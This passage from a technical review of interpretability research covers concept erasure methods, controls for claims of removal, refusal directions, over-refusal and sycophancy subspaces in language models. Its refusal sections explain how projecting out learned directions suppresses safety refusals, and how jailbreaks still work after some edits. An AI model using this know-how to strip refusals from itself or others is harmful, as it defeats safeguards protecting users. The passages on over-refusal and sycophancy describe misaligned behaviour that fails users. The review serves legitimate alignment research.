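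Malik and ElSherief found that nonlinear probes could still identify the persona after INLP. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any edit could hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless the researchers know in detail how the data were generated. A removal only has to prevent later layers from using the concept, but researchers seldom know what computations those layers perform.

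A probe may also still predict the label within a topic after it can no longer do so across the whole dataset. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then used the edited activations to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised the right profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158, probably in part because LEACE equalised the averages for women and men overall but not within each profession. Similarly, if flattery moves activations one way in conversations about poetry and the opposite way in conversations about medicine, the averages for flattering and non-flattering responses can match overall while a probe trained on either topic alone still detects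 flattery.

Later layers can also rebuild the removed information. Belrose and colleagues address this with a procedure called concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE at the first layer and apply it, run the edited activations through the next layer, fit and apply LEACE again there, and repeat this to the end of the model. Fitting every layer on the unedited model could miss some of the information, because each edit changes the activations that later layers produce.

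Removing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B's activations raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing an equally large random subspace at every layer left the loss at 0.69. An older erasure method, which also stops linear probes from detecting the concept but makes larger edits, raised the loss to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 from guessing by word frequency alone. So two edits that both hide a concept from linear probes can differ greatly in their effect on the model, and using the more damaging one would lead to an overestimate of how much the model depends on the concept.

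### Whether the model depends on what it lost

A drop in performance after a removal suggests that the model needed the information, but it could also come from damage to something else. Elazar and colleagues designed amnesic probing in 2021 to tell these apart. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, lay it out as four questions:

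1. Can a probe read the property from the activations?
2. Does the model perform worse after the property is gone?
3. Is the loss larger than the loss from removing equally many random directions?
4. Does giving the correct labels back restore performance?

The random removal in question 3 is the random-subspace control. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues showed how much it matters by erasing grammatical information from BERT and measuring how accurately the model still predicted words. Before any removal, accuracy was 94.1%. For the 41 labels that describe a word's grammatical role, the results were:

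| Method | Projections | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after as many random projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

Removing grammatical roles with INLP harmed BERT severely, but random projections did even more harm (last column), so the INLP result isn't evidence that BERT depends on grammatical roles. BERT's activations have only 768 entries, so 779 projections, many of which must overlap, leave little information of any kind. With the other two methods, removing grammatical roles did clearly more harm than the random removal.

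Restoring the correct labels brought accuracy to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE and to 87% after INLP. The test required changing the output layer, which sharply reduced accuracy by itself, so the restored accuracy is more informative than the size of the recovery. The lower accuracy after INLP suggests that it had destroyed information that the labels couldn't replace.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) examines the more common practice of deleting one probe direction and checking whether the model gets worse. It studies small models on formal tasks, not personas. In one task the model tracks whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits is odd or even (parity), and in another it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. In every case checked, a fresh probe trained at the same layer after the removal recovered the original accuracy, for example 98.8% after the removal against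 98.7% before.

Projecting out the direction a probe uses may not test whether the model needs the information, because the activation may contain another copy. Suppose the model writes the answer y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first entry. Projecting out that entry leaves (0, y). If the model also uses the first entry, its performance collapses even though the answer is still there. If it uses the second, its performance doesn't change, even though it may depend completely on the answer.

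Jiang then used INLP to remove whole subspaces and measured what fraction of its advantage over guessing each model lost. On parity, the pretrained models Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M lost 0.71 and 0.89, compared with less than 0.03 for random subspaces of the same size. Deleting a single direction had reduced Pythia's accuracy on this task by at most 3.6 percentage points at any layer, so the single-direction test would have missed its dependence on the subspace. The comparison was less clear on bracket depth, where Pythia lost 0.92 when Jiang removed 256 of 768 directions, but also lost 0.42 when the 256 directions were random.

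The erasure was also incomplete in most cases, with only 4 of 16 runs on pretrained models bringing the probe down to chance within the limit of 256 directions. Jiang attributes this to redundancy, arguing that wider activations hold the answer in more places. The theorem suggests a simpler explanation, which is that INLP needs so many directions because it deletes probe directions, and these are inefficient for removal. Parity has two values, so removing one direction is enough to erase it linearly, and the 11 levels of bracket depth need at most ten. Repeating the experiment with LEACE would be a fairer test, since removing ten random directions would probably do little harm.

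### Sufficient directions and necessary directions

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce the trait, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. The two tests often give different results. On a parity task in Mamba-130M, Jiang copied the activation at one late layer from a run on one input into a run on another. This moved the model 97.5% of the way to the first input's answer, even though deleting any single direction from that layer had almost no effect.

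In an 80-layer model, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested the effects of adding and removing the direction for a behaviour it labels derailing. Adding the direction was enough to produce the behaviour. Removing it at every layer reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. Derailed responses fell from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50, and from 23 to 5 when the fitting and testing halves of the data were swapped.

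Either a second dimension or an imprecise estimate of the direction would explain the remainder. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82. If each differs from a single true direction by an independent error of the same size, projecting out either one leaves about 42% of the true direction's length. The direction also came from layer 40 alone, and may not have matched the behaviour's direction at the other 79 layers.

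The effect of a removal also depends on where in the model it is made. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) removed 8 to 32 probe directions from the residual stream of a small model that matches brackets, with only weak effects. Removing the same directions only from the vectors that determine attention, the mechanism by which one token draws on others, reduced the attention on the relevant bracket by 0.78 to 0.89. Keeping only those directions also disrupted the attention, so they were necessary there but not sufficient.

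Even a large, clean effect can be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second. The output is x, and it comes entirely from the third number, because the second is always zero and the first isn't used.

Copying the part of the activation along (1, 1, 0) from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5, as if (1, 1, 0) stored the input. The output changes because the edit uses the difference in the first number, which does not affect the output, to switch on the second, which is normally zero. Removal has the same flaw. Projecting (1, 1, 0) out of (x, 0, x) gives (x/2, −x/2, x), which makes the output zero for every x. But the third number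 still holds x, where a new probe would find it, so the zero output does not show that the direction is necessary. Projecting out the mean difference, which points along (1, 0, 1), removes x completely.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2. A direction inside one layer's hidden units appeared to control which of two names the model would write next, and editing it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%. Editing the whole set of hidden units didn't reduce the preference. When they dropped the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect under a similar check.

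In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion would also rule out explanations that most researchers would accept, and they attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute matters less for persona vectors, which usually come from averaging residual stream activations. It matters more when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect on the output, because that search can find a direction like (1, 1, 0).

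### How a removal damages other abilities

Directions overlap, so deleting a trait's direction also deletes part of whatever else the model represents along it. Some of this overlap arises because the contrast pairs also differ in other features, such as answer length. The rest exists in the model itself, and better pairs can't remove it.

Removing more directions does more damage, even when the directions are random. The effect is easy to see in Jiang's four-layer models because their activations have only 128 entries. On bracket depth, removing 32 random directions reduced the transformer's advantage over guessing by 0.04, while removing 100 reduced it by 0.59. Removing the same number of directions can therefore severely damage a narrow model while leaving a wide one unharmed.

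The amount of variance removed probably also affects the damage. A random direction in an activation of 4,096 entries carries on average 1/4,096 of the total variance, whereas the top principal directions carry far more and many later computations may use them. Removing a random subspace can therefore do too little damage to be a fair control. Jiang checked this by choosing random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's, and deleting any one of them reduced performance by at most 0.004. Deleting a single direction with high variance therefore did little harm in those models, but this may not hold for larger subspaces.

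A removal that has no effect on performance can also be misread. In the fine-tuned Mamba-130M, the probe's direction for parity carried no more variance than a random direction, so deleting it changed the activations very little. The lack of any effect on performance was therefore uninformative.

Setting the deleted part to zero can also do damage, as it did in the recurrent model that Marshall and colleagues edited. The replacement value doesn't always matter so much. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) switched off five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, replacing their output with its average reduced arithmetic performance by nearly the same amount as replacing it with zero.

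Removals usually apply at every token and often at many layers, so small errors can build up. Belrose and colleagues report that applying INLP at several layers turns a model's output into gibberish. In their tests, small random removals did far less damage, even at every layer. They left the loss of LLaMA models unchanged and raised that of the smallest Pythia model from 0.90 to 0.99 bits per byte. Editing only the activations that need it avoids some of this build-up. Activation capping, for example, edits only those outside a normal range.

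### Measured losses in knowledge, arithmetic and coherence

Removing a single direction usually causes little loss of knowledge. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) removed the refusal direction from six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Five models' scores changed by less than one percentage point. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 74.7% to 72.6%, while removing a random direction left it at 74.8%. With 1,000 questions, each score is uncertain by more than a point, so Qwen3-32B's drop might be due to chance.

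MMLU only requires a model to choose a letter, and these models had to do so within four tokens. A model could score well and still become incoherent in a long answer. Coherence therefore needs a separate test, especially at higher ranks, where Qwen2.5-3B began to lose coherence.

A larger removal can preserve general capabilities and still fail to change the behaviour it targets. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) deleted a whole subspace with a separate direction for each of many kinds of harm. General performance didn't change significantly, but jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, worked nearly as often as before. Classifiers in perpendicular directions could still detect harmfulness, which suggests that it has further components. The stable performance therefore shows only that an ineffective edit did no significant damage.

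Arithmetic may be more sensitive. *H-Probes* (2026) removed a subspace that represents how the steps of a problem relate to one another, then tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy on problems the model had previously solved fell by 5.49 points. Removing a random subspace of the same rank lowered it by 2.75 points, so reporting only the first number would have exaggerated the role of this subspace. A chat model of the same size started with lower accuracy and lost more from the random removal, so a control run on one model can't be used for another.

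The damage from a trained edit doesn't always increase with its rank. *SCALPEL* (2026) trained weight changes of rank 1, 2, 4 and 8 to disable particular skills, such as translation. Rank 2 was the most consistent and did very little harm to the model's general text prediction, while rank 8 slightly improved it. A trained edit can presumably use its extra rank to compensate for damage. Projecting out a subspace can only delete, so these results don't predict the effect of projecting out eight dimensions.

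Chen and colleagues measured the damage that steering with persona vectors does to general capabilities. They fine-tuned models on data that made them evil, sycophantic or prone to invent facts, then subtracted the matching vector while the models generated text. This weakened the traits, but it could also lower MMLU accuracy. Subtraction can do harm because it also changes activations that show no sign of the trait.

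Their alternative is to add the unwanted vector during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the shift towards the trait, training builds less of that shift into the weights, and the finished model runs on unedited activations. This prevented much of the change in personality with little or no loss on MMLU. In a preliminary test with correct medical answers as training data, the model scored 72.4% on MMLU before fine-tuning, 68.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 72.3% after steered fine-tuning. The test used one dataset and one vector, so it isn't strong evidence that steering protects knowledge in general. Both this method and the related one of projecting a direction out during fine-tuning have to be in place before the harmful training starts.

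### Ways to reduce the damage

Removing fewer directions is the most reliable way to limit the damage. In the BERT experiments, mean projection and LEACE each used 41 projections, compared with 779 for INLP, and made the grammatical labels nearly as hard to read. Probe accuracy was 14.3% after either method and 9.7% after INLP, while always guessing the most common label would score 11.4%. LEACE preserved more of BERT's word prediction than mean projection did, 86.8% against 79.5%, with the same probe accuracy. This is the pattern expected from the two-entry example, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report single runs on one model, and parts of grammar may not behave like traits. They warn that a few extreme examples can distort the averages, and they recommend starting with mean projection because it takes less computation.

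*Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a refinement that hides a label from linear probes while preserving the linear relation between the activations and a second label. This could help researchers protect an ability they expect the removal to damage, but only if they have labelled it.

Another approach is to clean the trait's direction before using it. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) did this for emotions. It ran 250 neutral stories through a model, found the principal directions that account for half of the variance in the activations, and projected these out of every emotion's direction. On new stories, the cleaned directions ranked the right emotion at 3.9 out of 23 on average, compared with 12 by chance. Without a comparison to the uncleaned directions, this doesn't show how much the cleaning helped. It also tests detection, not whether cleaning reduces the damage that removal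 does to ordinary text.

The theorem implies that cleaning a direction can make its removal incomplete. Suppose that in the two-entry example neutral text varies mainly along the first entry. Cleaning turns the mean difference (2, 1) into (0, 1), and projecting that out leaves the groups 2 apart in the first entry, so a new probe is again about 84% accurate. A cleaned direction does less harm because it removes less, but some of what it leaves may belong to the trait.

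*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* filters its steering vectors in nearly the opposite way, keeping only the part that lies within the model's usual activations. This is reasonable for steering, because adding an unusual vector can push the activations outside their usual range. If the same filter were used for removal, the subspace being removed would keep the high-variance directions that cleaning tries to spare.

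Subtracting only part of a trait leaves some of it in place. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves, under its assumptions about how traits combine, that subtracting one of two perpendicular traits can preserve the other, and that subtracting with a small coefficient can weaken a trait without destroying another that overlaps it. Suppose two trait directions of length one have a dot product of 0.5. An activation equal to the second direction has a score of 1 along that direction. Projecting out the first direction reduces this score to 0.75, while removing only half of the first direction's component reduces it to 0.875.

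Halving the strength of a removal halves the damage, but it also halves the reduction in the trait, so the damage per unit of reduction stays the same. Partial removal is worthwhile only if behaviour responds unevenly, for instance if a model stops flattering people once the trait falls below some threshold while its other abilities tolerate small changes. Researchers can check this by measuring both flattery and general capabilities at several removal strengths.

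### Controls for a claim of removal

A claim that an edit has removed a trait, and only that trait, needs at least the following.

1. **Behaviour on new prompts.** Researchers should choose the directions, layers and strength on one set of prompts and score the model's responses on another, including topics that the contrast pairs didn't cover. Running the same prompts with and without the edit allows a paired comparison, which is more sensitive.
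2. **A refitted probe.** This means training a new linear probe on the edited activations, at the edited layer and at later ones, and testing it on fresh examples both overall and within single topics. A nonlinear probe should follow. The probe and the edit must use the same version of the residual stream. Jiang found that software for some models returns the stream from one step earlier, and near the first and last layers the two versions differed by more than 90% in relative size.
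3. **Random subspaces of the same rank.** These should apply at the same layers and tokens as the real edit, over several random draws, and preferably include some with similar variance. *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which the whole estimation procedure runs again on shuffled labels. Any effect that survives the shuffling comes from the procedure or the data, and has nothing to do with the trait.
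4. **General capabilities at every rank.** Knowledge, arithmetic, instruction following and the coherence of long answers need separate scores for the unedited model, the real removal and the random one. The damage specific to the removal is the difference between the last two, but users of the edited model experience the whole loss.
5. **A separate test of sufficiency.** If the claim is that the subspace produces the trait, researchers also need to add its directions to neutral prompts and see whether the trait appears, since a successful removal can't establish this.

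## Refusal: one direction or several

The single-direction account has had its greatest success with refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction, the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, that controlled refusal. Deleting it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

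Later papers have examined whether other directions also have these effects, and whether the result extends to refusals unrelated to harm.

### Cones of refusal directions

A difference in means could not have revealed a second direction, so Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, defined a refusal direction by its effects and searched for vectors that had those effects. Under their definition, adding more of the direction must make refusal steadily more likely, and deleting it must stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

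The optimised directions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families differed from the mean differences, and removing them did less damage. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 unedited, 52.8 with the mean difference removed and 56.7 with the optimised direction removed. Two directions can therefore both control refusal but have different side effects when removed.

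Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of such directions. They looked for n perpendicular vectors b₁ to bₙ of length one such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ negative,

controls refusal. This region is a cone. If the basis vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). A five-dimensional cone is therefore a much weaker claim than a five-dimensional subspace in which every direction works. Deletion treats a direction and its opposite alike, so the cone covers 2 of the 32 possible patterns of signs, or a sixteenth of the lines in that subspace.

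Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. As a cone's dimension grew, its least effective directions got worse, and they got worse faster in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions stopped at four. The researchers suggest that activations with more entries leave room for more perpendicular directions. The largest Qwen model they tested has 5,120 entries per activation, and the smallest has 1,536.

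A single mechanism could also produce a cone. Suppose later layers produce a refusal whenever the activation's score along one axis exceeds a threshold. Deleting any direction close enough to that axis could bring the score below the threshold, and the directions within a given angle of an axis form a cone. In five dimensions, an axis can lie about 63 degrees from each of five perpendicular basis vectors, so deleting any one of them could prevent refusal by lowering the same score. But if the activation points along the axis, deleting one basis vector lowers the score by only a fifth, so this explanation works only for activations already near the threshold.

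### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Deleting one of two perpendicular directions from an activation leaves the score along the other unchanged at that layer, but it can change that score at later layers, because the next layer computes its output from the whole activation. For example, suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the next layer adds the first entry to the second, giving (2, 3). If the first entry is set to zero beforehand, the next layer receives (0, 1) and outputs (0, 1), so the second entry is 1 instead of 3.

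Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the mean difference, but deleting either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition than perpendicularity, representational independence, which requires that deleting either direction leave the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer considered.

Several refusal directions were approximately independent, in this sense, of the mean difference and of the directions found before them. Each new direction tended to have a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of these directions together suppressed more refusals, and deleting four or more suppressed more than deleting the mean difference did. Combining mean differences from different layers brought no such gain. The independent directions therefore seem to contribute separately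 to refusal, which the cone alone could not establish.

These directions come from a search for large effects on the output, and such a search can find a direction the model does not normally use, as in the network of Makelov and colleagues. Wollschläger and colleagues partly address this by showing that changes to the input text can lower the activation along the first independent direction. They also acknowledge that they optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which may have made the directions less distinct. Two directions could also pass the independence test and still influence a single later decision, since the test tracks only the two directions themselves.

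### Steering dimensionality

Rather than count the directions that have an effect, Wang and colleagues ask how many are needed for reliable control. For a subspace of k directions, let S_add(k) be the share of responses in which adding the directions induces the behaviour, and S_abl(k) the share in which projecting them out suppresses it. A response counts only if it is coherent. The steering dimensionality is the smallest number t that meets two conditions:

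- Up to t directions, neither score falls as the subspace grows:
 S_add(k+1) ≥ S_add(k) and S_abl(k+1) ≥ S_abl(k) for k < t.
- Beyond t directions, both scores level off:
 S_add(k) ≈ S_add(t) and S_abl(k) ≈ S_abl(t) for k ≥ t.

Wang and colleagues measured these scores in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, using K-means, PCA and SVD to build subspaces of one, two, three and five directions from 200 contrast pairs. They did this separately for refusals that come from safety training and refusals that the model's instructions require. They tested adding the directions on 50 harmless questions. They tested removing them on four sets of 50 prompts, which ranged from plain harmful requests to harmless questions with an instruction to refuse everything.

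For refusal learned in safety training, a single direction brought S_add close to its maximum in both models and was enough to suppress refusals of harmful requests. Further directions added little. In each model, at least two of the estimators found a single direction that reliably controlled refusal. Wang and colleagues take this as agreement with Wollschläger's finding of several refusal directions, but they compared only the directions' effects, not the angles between them, so the estimators may have found nearly the same direction.

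For refusal on instruction, by contrast, even five directions did not give reliable control. In Llama, adding directions from K-means stopped helping after about three, and removal was ineffective at every number of directions. In Qwen, removal did change refusals, but outputs lost coherence at three and five directions, so only the results for one and two are easy to interpret. Those two results can't show whether control would have levelled off with more directions.

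The Llama result is cleaner, but it doesn't show that refusal on instruction has more than five dimensions. Removing those five directions failed on all four sets of prompts, including the plain harmful requests, where removing one direction from the safety contrast is enough. The estimated subspace therefore missed a direction that Llama's refusals are known to depend on, so the failure shows only that these five directions were not the right ones.

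The choice of contrast may explain the failure. For safety refusals, Wang and colleagues compared activations at the end of a prompt, before the model had answered. For refusal on instruction, they compared activations at the end of a completed response. A direction that distinguishes finished refusals from finished answers may have little to do with what caused the refusal. Alternatively, a model told to refuse everything may be playing a prompted persona, using the same computations it uses to follow any other instruction. In that case, there would be no subspace specific to refusal, and removing what the model does use would damage its other abilities, as it seemed to in Qwen.

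Wang and colleagues also projected out the safety subspace while the model was instructed to refuse everything, but this suppressed few of the refusals. The direction that controls safety refusals has little effect on instructed refusals, even though the two can be worded almost identically.

### Refusals of different kinds

Models also decline requests because a question is incomplete, because they lack the ability, or because the user has mistaken them for a person. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate mean-difference direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen-7B-Chat. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (angles of 53 to 66 degrees), and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety and content-policy categories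 formed one cluster, and those about missing information or abilities formed another.

Each direction came from 32 prompts of each type, so sampling error probably lowered some of these similarities. Ten of the categories also shared one pool of harmless prompts, which would have raised the similarities among those ten. The clustering is therefore more informative than the exact figures.

Adding these directions had similar effects. In Gemma, each of the 11 raised the refusal rate to between 92% and 100% on prompts that call for refusal, and to between 93% and 100% on harmless ones. Because the model refused nearly everything, any differences between the directions would have been hard to see. Joad and colleagues report that at lower strengths the directions still followed much the same trade-off between the two rates, though those for non-safety categories saturated more slowly. The one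 clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which produced rates of 50% and 47%, compared with 50% on both, by design, for the unsteered model.

The directions differed more in the wording of the refusals. The directions from requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and some safety directions produced moral judgements.

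Removing the directions showed much larger differences between them. In Gemma, removing any single category's direction eliminated at most 14.1% of refusals on a mixed test set, while removing a direction computed from all 11 categories together eliminated 81.1%. The figures were 39.1% and 69.5% in Llama, and 73.5% and 87.1% in Qwen. Joad and colleagues also report that removing the main safety direction made refusals of harmful requests collapse. This is hard to reconcile with Gemma's results on the mixed set, where removing the same direction eliminated only 1.8% of refusals, unless the effect depends heavily on the test prompts.

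A simple model explains why adding and removing directions give such different results. Suppose each category's direction has length one and is the sum of a part common to all categories and a part unique to that category, with all these parts perpendicular to each other. If any two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the common part has a length of about 0.71. Adding any of the directions then pushes the activation along the common part at 71% strength, and scaling the direction up somewhat makes up the difference. But projecting out one category's direction leaves 71% of the common direction. Averaging all 11 directions mostly cancels the unique parts, so projecting out the average leaves only 29%.

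Joad and colleagues found a similar arrangement using sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In Gemma and Llama, a small set of features distinguished refused from answered prompts in many categories, while many other features did so in only one or a few. Adding the average direction of a category's top ten features produced much the same trade-off, and adding random features had a much weaker effect. They conclude that the common features largely determine whether the model refuses, while the rarer ones determine how it refuses.

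### Over-refusal

Over-refusal is when a model mistakenly declines a request, such as refusing to translate a sentence because it mentions killing. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares over-refusals with correct refusals in Llama-3.1-8B across five tasks, including translation and sentiment analysis.

For correct refusals, a single direction captured 79.7% of the set of directions computed separately for each task. If this is a share of squared length, and the directions have equal lengths, the cosine similarities between tasks are roughly 0.7 to 0.8, higher than Joad and colleagues found between most of their categories. The over-refusal direction varied more by task, and its average had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests at layer 17. It also took substantially more principal directions to capture 80% of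 the variance in the activations of over-refused prompts.

That last comparison is weaker evidence about over-refusal than it appears. Maskey and colleagues counted the principal directions of the activations themselves, not of differences between matched pairs, so the variance includes topic, wording and task. Task had a strong influence on these activations. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separated clusters, the separation between tasks scored 0.45 at its best layer, while the separation between refused and answered prompts within a task reached only 0.17. The main dataset also had just 48 cases of over-refusal, 20 from sentiment analysis and 28 from translation, so its evidence for variation between tasks comes from only two tasks.

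The removal test is more informative. Projecting out the direction for harmful requests reduced correct refusals from 65% to 20% and over-refusals from 55% to 25%. An edit that took account of the task eliminated the over-refusals and left 30% of harmful requests refused. Maskey and colleagues conclude that a single shared direction is the wrong tool for fixing over-refusal. This is fair, since projecting it out removed a larger share of correct refusals than of over-refusals. But it also removed more than half of the over-refusals. The two kinds of refusal evidently share a component, and over-refusal has further components that depend on the task. These percentages come from single runs on small samples.

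### How training changes the rank

The number of directions may depend on how developers trained the model to refuse. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, examined this in OLMo-2-1B, a small open model whose intermediate training stages are public. He subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from each activation for a harmful one, stacked the results as a matrix, and measured its stable rank:

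stable rank = (sum of all squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)

The stable rank is 1 if every row lies along one line, and k if k directions carry equal weight. The four differences in the earlier worked example have a stable rank of 20/16, or 1.25. On 60 prompts, OLMo's refusals had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, so one direction accounted for a large share of the total.

Labunets traces this concentration to the opening words of refusals. Training pushes the final activation towards the vector for the correct next token, so if nearly every refusal in the training data begins with "I", it pushes nearly every activation in the same direction. He proved that the stable rank of the matrix of target opening tokens is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common one. The stable rank is 1.25 if 80% of refusals start with the same token, and 4 if refusals are split equally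 among four opening tokens. Later computations change the stable rank, so the activations need not have the same rank as the targets.

To test the idea, he trained copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening tokens. He compared the copies at the first point where each refused at least 60% of the time. Copies with more varied openings showed a higher stable rank, and removing the mean difference reduced their refusals less. Because the questions were the same for every copy, differences in topic can't explain this result.

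Rank can't be the whole explanation, however. Across the released stages of OLMo, a working refusal direction was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example responses. Later stages had nearly the same direction and a similar stable rank, yet removing the direction had a much larger effect in those stages. Labunets tested only the removal of single directions, and only in one model with a billion parameters. The study therefore shows that training can reduce how much one direction controls refusal, but not that several directions together would restore that control.

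### Do the findings conflict?

Finding one direction that is enough to control refusal doesn't rule out the existence of others. Arditi and colleagues found a direction that stops refusal when deleted and produces it when added. If refusal required two separate signals at once, deleting either would stop it, but adding only one would not produce it. If either signal were enough, adding one would produce refusal, but stopping it would require deleting both. The direction they found therefore probably doesn't correspond to just one signal in either arrangement.

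A sum with a threshold fits better. Suppose a harmful request produces contributions of 3, 2 and 2 along three directions, and the model refuses whenever the total exceeds 4.5. Deleting the largest contribution leaves 4, so the model no longer refuses. Deleting one of the smaller ones leaves 5, so it still refuses, but deleting both leaves 3, and it doesn't. On a harmless request, enough steering along any of the three directions will produce a refusal. This reproduces the main results: one direction is enough to control refusal, other directions have weaker effects, those effects add up, and directions that steer alike can differ greatly when removed. No study has shown that models compute refusal this way, but the example shows that the results don't contradict each other.

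Wang and colleagues found that control of safety refusals levels off after one direction, but Wollschläger and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B it kept improving up to at least four. The two studies used different models and chose their extra directions differently. Wang's second and third directions come from the largest patterns among the contrast pairs, which may not affect behaviour, whereas Wollschläger's search selected every direction for its effect on refusal. A steering dimensionality of one therefore means only that the next directions chosen by a particular method added little. Measuring Wang's two scores with Wollschläger's independent directions, in the same model and where the first direction leaves room for improvement, would show whether any further direction helps.

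## Sycophancy: several behaviours under one name

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, covers behaviours that look quite different, such as accepting a wrong answer and praising a dull question. Many studies still measure it with a single score and represent it as a single direction in activation space. More recent studies divide it by behaviour, motive or subject matter, but their findings differ on how separate these parts are inside a model.

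### Two kinds of agreement, and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues define the behaviours they study by comparing the user's claim, the model's answer and the truth. If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model also answers 5, that is sycophantic agreement. If the user claims it is 6 and the model answers 6, that is genuine agreement. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated flattery of the user, such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the claim is right.

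To avoid counting ignorance as sycophancy, they kept only questions that the model could answer when nobody suggested an answer. The model had to be right in at least 80% of 50 samples, and the right answer had to be at least about 2.7 times as likely as the next best. Praise can't be checked against a correct answer in this way, so they introduced the user as a mathematics professor, which would make it insincere to call the user brilliant for working out 18 − 12.

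In the nine-dataset subspaces described earlier, the cosine similarity between the two kinds of agreement in Qwen3-30B was about 0.99 up to layer 10, fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and rose moderately after layer 30. Praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both kinds at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

There is a simpler way to get the same numbers. Sycophantic agreement is always wrong and genuine agreement is always right, so a model that represents agreement and correctness separately would also separate the two. Suppose one entry of the activation is 1 when the answer agrees with the user and −1 when it doesn't, and another is r when the answer is correct and −r when it is wrong. Sycophantic agreement is then (1, −r) and genuine agreement is (1, r), while the two kinds of disagreement are (−1, r) and (−1, −r). If all four are equally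 common, subtracting the average of the other three from each kind of agreement gives directions proportional to (1, −r) and (1, r), and

cosine similarity = (1 − r²) / (1 + r²)

With r = 0.07 this is 0.99, and with r = 0.93 it is 0.07. A model that detects agreement early and computes correctness by layer 25 would therefore produce the observed change, with no direction specific to sycophancy. The two dimensions would be agreement and correctness. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty. The answer matters for removing sycophancy, because correct disagreement, (−1, r), lies exactly opposite sycophantic agreement, (1, −r). Projecting out the direction for sycophantic agreement would also erase the signal for correcting the user.

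### Steering one behaviour at a time

Vennemeyer and colleagues steered with each direction to test whether the separate directions also had separate effects. The table gives the change in the targeted behaviour, averaged across layers, and the largest change in either of the other two behaviours, both in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
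| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

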